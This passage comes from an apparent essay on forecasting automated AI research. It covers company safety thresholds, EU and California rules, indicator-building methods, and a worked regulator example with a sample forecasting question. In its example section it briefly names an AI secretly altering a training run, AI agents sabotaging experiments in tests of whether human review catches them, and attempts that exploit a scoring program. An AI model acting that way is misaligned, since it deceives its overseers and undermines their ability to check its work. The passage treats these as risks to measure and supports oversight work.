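Supporters of fixed thresholds want companies to bind themselves before they have a valuable model to sell. Astra is their best example, because a threshold written in 2025 led OpenAI to pause work in 2026. A published rule also lets outsiders compare a company's conduct with it, as in the argument over whether Anthropic had broken or weakened its own rule. But a company can rewrite a voluntary rule when following it becomes expensive, and outsiders can seldom see the test results needed to apply it.

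A trend can show that a threshold is approaching. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites Anthropic estimates of at least 1.5 and about 1.7, which preceded METR's estimate of 1.9. The estimates are not fully comparable, because the rise from 1.7 to 1.9 came partly from including unreleased models, but they give more warning than repeated "no" answers to a milestone question.

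Anthropic's August report shows how much a yes-or-no answer can leave out. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version put AI's effect on research at "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a value above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. That figure would have prepared readers for November much better than "not yet".

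Trends don't always give earlier notice, however. OpenAI classifies its fivefold speed-up as a lagging indicator and an AI that surpasses human researchers as a leading one. A change of pace takes months to measure, and in METR's case the public learned about it in November, after a year of faster progress. Nobody is committed to acting on a trend until someone sets a threshold, which then has the same weaknesses as any other. When the estimate is 1.9 with a wide interval, the company's preferred reading can determine whether the threshold counts as crossed. Anthropic had a lot at stake, because it was preparing for what *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes as possibly the largest stock market flotation ever.

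### What regulators ask for

GovAI notes that company policies served as a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union. These laws mostly require companies to define and explain their own thresholds, instead of setting one level of dangerous ability for everyone. California's SB 53, for instance, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that includes how they set and assess their thresholds for catastrophic risk.

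The EU's AI Act does set one numerical threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses "systemic risk", and it gives the model's developer extra duties. Leading models passed this threshold years ago. The amount of computing used in training is easier to verify than the ability to build a weapon, but it indicates little about which dangers a model poses.

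The EU's voluntary 2025 Code of Practice combines milestones with forecasts. Developers who sign it define measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, including at least one that their model has not reached. They also estimate when one of their models will exceed the highest tier reached so far. They can give this estimate as a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on surveys and pooled forecasts. They must also state their assumptions, which others can later compare with what happened.

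The European Commission can also enforce the Act, which gives an outside body some power to challenge a company's answer. The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026) that since 2 August the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself and restrict their sale. It can also fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

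Anthropic has also proposed that the law require tests for biological weapons, hacking, loss of control and automated research, and that an agency be able to act on the results. Its own policy has no threshold for hacking. OpenAI has proposed that developers share a set of thresholds and prove at each one that their safeguards are adequate. ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that one of the measures would be perplexity. Perplexity is closely related to pretraining loss and likewise misses much of what models learn in later training. OpenAI has not proposed a value for the threshold.

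## How should a set of indicators be built?

A safety policy needs milestones so that people know when to act, and trends so that they have time to prepare. Researchers have published three methods that can combine the two. Each is a way to find smaller questions relevant to a question that is too large or too distant to forecast well.

### Clusters of short-term questions

In 2020 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University used a crowd to forecast what technology and security policy would look like in 2025. Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020), in *Future Indices*, describe the method in five steps:

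1. Break each scenario into predictors, such as rising tension between the US and China.
2. Choose metrics for each predictor. For tension, these were trade, visas for Chinese citizens, American opinion of China, and Chinese incursions into Japanese airspace.
3. Collect past values and have the crowd forecast future ones.
4. Compare the crowd's forecast with a projection of the past trend.
5. Combine the differences.

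The comparison gives a "trend departure":

trend departure = gap between forecast and projection ÷ the projection's 95% confidence interval

The crowd expected US-China trade of $505 billion in 2021, which was $142 billion below the projection. Dividing that gap by the interval of $156 billion gives a departure of 0.9. The other three metrics had departures of 1.1, 0.5 and 0, for an average of 0.6. Giving trade half the weight and the incursions a tenth raises the average to 0.8.

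Page and colleagues did not calculate a score for each scenario. They had few metrics, and another round of averaging would have magnified the errors. One metric, remote software jobs, would also have dominated because its departure was 5.2, presumably due to the pandemic.

The crowd's forecasts pointed to rising tension and, more weakly, to a growing AI industry, which is roughly what happened. In March 2021 CSET reported that, in early results, the crowd had beaten projections from historical data. This matters because the method adds something to a trend line only if the crowd has good reasons for departing from it.

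In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute used a similar cluster to study whether AI was speeding up its own development. It asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel about programming scores, junior hiring, company valuations and data centres. The median expert expected people with up to a year's experience to remain about 7% of new hires at the top 15 technology companies through 2040. Some panellists attributed this to AI and others to the wider economy, so the hiring figure alone would be weak evidence of automation.

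The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) grades 12 indicators in its "Takeoff Tracker". As of May 2026, seven showed no evidence of an AI takeoff, three showed mild evidence and two showed strong evidence. By August, the lab had renamed it the "Transformation Tracker", and seven indicators again showed no evidence, this time of "transformation" (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *AI Economic Indicators*, 2026). Takeoff and transformation are different things to look for, and a government can't work out how to respond to either from the number of indicators at each grade.

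### Conditional trees

A conditional tree starts from a feared outcome and works back to earlier events that would change people's estimate of its probability. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Participants first estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They then named events they thought had at least a 10% chance of happening by an earlier date, often 2030, and would raise that estimate a lot. The interviewer repeated the exercise for later dates, and each event became a branching point in the tree.

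The researchers turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, and then about 20 minutes each on a shortlist. They estimated how likely each event was and how likely extinction would be if it happened. From these numbers, McCaslin and colleagues calculated how much of the uncertainty about extinction each answer would remove on average:

| Question | Uncertainty removed |
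|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | 6.34% |
| AI systems stop many people from voting, moving freely or using their assets | 3.55% |
| A computer passes the Kurzweil–Kapor Turing test | 0.27% |
| Governments restrict computing power | 0.13% |

The last two questions came from forecasting platforms, where they were among the most popular. Of the questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms.

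Even the best question removed less than 7% of the uncertainty, and a Yes would mean that AI had already killed many people. Ranking questions by this measure alone therefore favours late warnings. The sample was also tiny, so one person's strong opinion could raise a question's rank. The one-minute forecasts were a poor filter too, since a question about AI making purchases by itself, drawn at random from the bottom half, ranked second among the experts' questions for 2030.

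People who disagree about AI learn from different events. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that worried participants would learn most from questions about alignment research, while sceptics would learn most from questions about lethal technologies and demonstrations of harm. A set of indicators meant to settle their disagreement therefore needs both kinds of question.

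METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) applied conditional questions to automated AI research. Eight experts and ten superforecasters estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration before 2029, defined as effective compute growing as much in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters. When asked to assume that AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the groups gave medians of 20.5% and 18%, which narrowed the gap between them from 12 points to 2.5. AI beating humans on RE-Bench's day-long tasks would have given them little information, because many already expected that by 2027.

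### Canary abilities

*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) describes a way to find AI abilities that could serve as warnings, as canaries once warned miners of bad air. Experts list what current methods cannot do, and overcoming each limitation becomes a milestone. They then draw arrows from each milestone to the ones it would make possible. A canary is a milestone with many outgoing arrows, or one that is the only route to something important.

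Cremer and Whittlestone tried this with limitations taken from interviews with 25 experts, but they drew the arrows themselves instead of holding the group discussion that the method relies on. One of their three canaries was "flexible memory", the ability to store knowledge and update it with new information. They expected it to make continual learning possible, among other abilities. Another was a type of abstract representation that they thought underlies grammar and mathematical reasoning.

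Five years later, it is hard to say whether the map was right. AI now proves research-level theorems, but nobody had specified a test for the underlying representations, so we can't tell whether that canary came first. The choice of memory has held up better. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 workshop, still lists learning new facts and skills on the fly as something AI lacked and would probably need to automate AI research.

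Toner and colleagues also rank research work in four levels, from engineering through experiments and ideas to strategy. They knew of no benchmarks for ideas or strategy, and evidence about those may appear only shortly before full automation, so they suggest measuring how fast AI moves up through the lower levels. The OECD worked with more than 50 experts to grade nine abilities on five-level scales. These scales could supply the milestones for a canary map, but someone would still have to draw the arrows between the milestones.

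### An example for automated AI research

Suppose a regulator must decide when to send outside auditors into AI companies to check research done by AI agents. It fears a threefold acceleration, as METR's pilot defined it, because people might then be unable to review the work. Recruiting the auditors takes six months, so an indicator is useful here only if it gives at least six months' notice.

The regulator follows three trend metrics:

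| Metric | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon on METR's tasks | Can rise before companies hand over real work | Companies can train for similar tasks |
| Share of 4–8 hour research tasks that agents finish without help | Covers real work | The company picks and grades the tasks |
| Computing as a share of research spending | Accountants can check it | Rises late, and also when chips get dearer |

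The last metric comes from *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), which proposes 14 metrics. The paper recommends using several together so that the strengths of one can make up for the weaknesses of another.

A simple calculation shows why the weaknesses should differ. Suppose each metric has a 20% chance of a false alarm, and the regulator acts only when at least two of the three cross their thresholds. If the errors are independent, the chance of a false alarm is:

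3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%

If each metric also has a 20% chance of missing a real acceleration, the regulator's chance of missing it also falls to 10.4%. Three benchmarks made of similar programming tasks would tend to be wrong together, so the regulator would gain almost nothing from using three instead of one.

Since nobody knows what time horizon marks the start of danger, the regulator sets a band of thresholds:

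- at 160 hours, it starts recruiting auditors;
- at 500 hours, the auditors begin work;
- at 1,600 hours, a person outside the research team must approve every large training run.

At METR's November rate of 3.6 months per doubling, the steps are about six months apart, which is the time the regulator needs. If the doubling time returns to seven months, the steps are nearly a year apart, and the only consequence is that the regulator hired some people early. The other two metrics need their own bands. For OpenAI's delegated tasks, where the success rate was 35% in October 2026, the thresholds might be 50%, 65% and 80%.

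Milestones cover what these metrics miss. One is reached when more than half of a company's experimental computing goes to experiments that an AI designed, which would suggest that the company's leaders trust AI's judgement about what to study. To assess human review, testers instruct an AI to sabotage experiments in a copy of the company's systems, and a second milestone is reached if the company's checks miss more than a fifth of the attempts. Chan and colleagues propose such tests, but note that the tests do not show whether an AI would attempt sabotage without being told to.

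The regulator should not rely on a company's announcement that its model has crossed a threshold. In October 2026, FutureSearch (2026) estimated a roughly 31% chance that Google DeepMind would report crossing one of its thresholds for automated AI research by the end of 2027. That estimate depends on what the company chooses to report as well as on what its models can do.

### One question in full

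The regulator's middle threshold could become this forecasting question:

> **Will an AI model reach a 50% time horizon of at least 500 hours before 1 January 2028?**
>
> 1. *Measure.* The question resolves Yes if METR tests a model, released or not, before that date and publishes a central estimate of at least 500 hours by 31 March 2028. The organisers use the estimate shown on METR's website 60 days after first publication.
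> 2. *Test and cost.* Each attempt may use up to $50 of computing, at list prices, for every hour the task takes a person. An attempt that exploits the scoring program counts as a failure.
> 3. *Saturation.* If METR can give only a lower limit below 500 hours, the model gets one attempt at each of ten reserve tasks. Specialists must have estimated that each takes a person 400–600 hours, and METR must have kept the tasks secret since before the question opened. Five or more successes count as a Yes.
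> 4. *Revision.* If METR changes its tasks or method, it converts new estimates to the scale in use on 1 January 2027, using the median ratio for at least three models measured both ways. If it cannot, clause 3 applies.
> 5. *Discontinuation.* If METR publishes no estimates for six months, a second evaluator, named before the question opens, runs the reserve tasks under the same cost limit.
> 6. *No or annulled.* The question resolves No if no model qualifies and, after 1 October 2027, an evaluator has tested at least one of the three models that led the Epoch Capabilities Index on that day. If no evaluator has, the organisers annul the question.
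> 7. *Disputes.* Three people, named in advance and with no financial ties to AI developers, decide disputes by majority within 30 days and publish their reasons. They may interpret these clauses but not change the threshold.

The 60-day wait would have been long enough to include METR's correction to its result for Claude Opus 4.6. The cost limit allows $25,000 of computing for each attempt at a 500-hour task. Clause 6 prevents the question from being answered No only because nobody ran the test.

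The reserve tasks give a rough answer. A model with a true success rate of 30% on such tasks would pass 15% of the time, one with a rate of 50% would pass 62% of the time, and one with a rate of 70% would pass 95% of the time. More tasks would give a more precise result but cost more.

### How much is an indicator worth?

An indicator "fires" when its metric crosses the threshold or its milestone happens. To find out what it is worth, a forecaster estimates the probability of the feared outcome if it fires and if it does not. In these invented examples, the probability of a threefold acceleration is 20% before anyone knows the result:

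| Indicator | Chance it fires | Acceleration if it fires | Acceleration if not | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500-hour time horizon | 40% | 38% | 8% | 13.5% |
| AI beats humans on day-long tasks | 90% | 21% | 11% | 0.6% |
| AI secretly alters a training run | 2% | 69% | 19% | 3% |

The two conditional probabilities, weighted by how likely each result is, must average to the original 20%. For the time horizon, 0.4 × 38% + 0.6 × 8% = 20%. Forecasters who skip this check often give inconsistent probabilities.

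The last column shows how much knowing the result would improve the forecaster's expected Brier score, as a share of the improvement from knowing the outcome itself. For the time horizon:

(0.4 × 0.18² + 0.6 × 0.12²) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8) = 0.0216 ÷ 0.16 = 13.5%

Here 0.18 is the distance from 20% to 38%, and 0.12 is the distance from 20% to 8%. McCaslin and colleagues use logarithms instead of squares, which ranks these three indicators in the same order.

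The day-long tasks are a weak indicator because the forecaster already expects AI to master them. The secret alteration would be alarming, but it probably won't happen, so watching for it removes little uncertainty on average. It may still be worth watching for if companies already have to report such incidents.

Another test of an indicator is whether it could change a decision. Suppose sending auditors is worth the cost when the chance of acceleration exceeds 25%. The regulator would then send them if the time horizon result raised the chance to 38%, but not if it lowered the chance to 8%. The day-long tasks would put the chance at either 21% or 11%, so the regulator wouldn't send auditors in either case and has no reason to track those tasks.

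These values can't simply be added up, because indicators overlap. If the time-horizon indicator has already been triggered, a jump in completed research tasks may not be surprising. McCaslin and colleagues handled this by asking superforecasters to estimate the risk under all 16 combinations of answers to four yes-or-no questions. Five indicators would have 32 combinations, which is a good reason to keep a set small.

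### Objections

Building indicators this way takes a lot of labour and money. McCaslin and colleagues call their own method labour-intensive and suggest writing only one or two questions per interview. Bosse and colleagues showed that AI can now do much of the drafting, and some questions don't need a crowd of forecasters. *AI safety forecasting questions* (Sempere, 2023) sorts questions by whether they suit a quick estimate, longer research or a forecasting tournament. The cost of testing is harder to reduce. The model question's cost limit allows about $250,000 of computing for one run through the ten reserve tasks, and the specialists' fees would be extra. That is a small expense for a regulator deciding whether to audit the largest AI companies, though a large one for a forecasting website's question.

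AI developers could also game the indicators by training on tasks similar to the test tasks or by publishing only their good results. Toner and colleagues point out that developers may publish selectively to attract investors. Secret tasks and outside testers make gaming harder. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report sensitive figures to governments in confidence, perhaps as industry-wide totals. However, Toner and colleagues warn that strict legal disclosure requirements could make companies more guarded, for example by giving their lawyers more say over what they share.

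Page and colleagues warn that forecasters who want a particular policy could skew their forecasts to get it. Rewarding accuracy discourages this on questions that resolve soon, but not on conditional forecasts about 2100.

A canary map might speed up the dangerous research by showing people what to work on. The book version of *Artificial Canaries* acknowledges this risk but concludes that the benefits of early public debate outweigh it. For automated AI research the extra risk is probably small, because the leading companies are already pursuing it openly.

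False precision is a harder objection to answer, since the 38% and 8% in the example are only judgements. Cremer and Whittlestone caution that for very broad questions numbers might make a map look more certain than it is, though they neither favour numerical methods nor rule them out. One answer is to check whether the ranking stays the same when the numbers change. If the chance of acceleration after a 500-hour horizon were 30% instead of 38%, the indicator would remove only 4% of the uncertainty instead of 13.5%, but 4% is still about seven times as much as the day-long tasks would remove.

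Evidence may also fail to change anyone's mind. Toner and colleagues found that people who expect fast progress can blame an AI's failures on poor software tools, while people who expect slow progress can say that the tasks AI has automated were the easy ones. Writing down both conditional probabilities in advance makes it harder to explain away the evidence. A forecaster who said 8% if the time horizon stayed below 500 hours but still says 20% after it does has to explain what was wrong with the first number.
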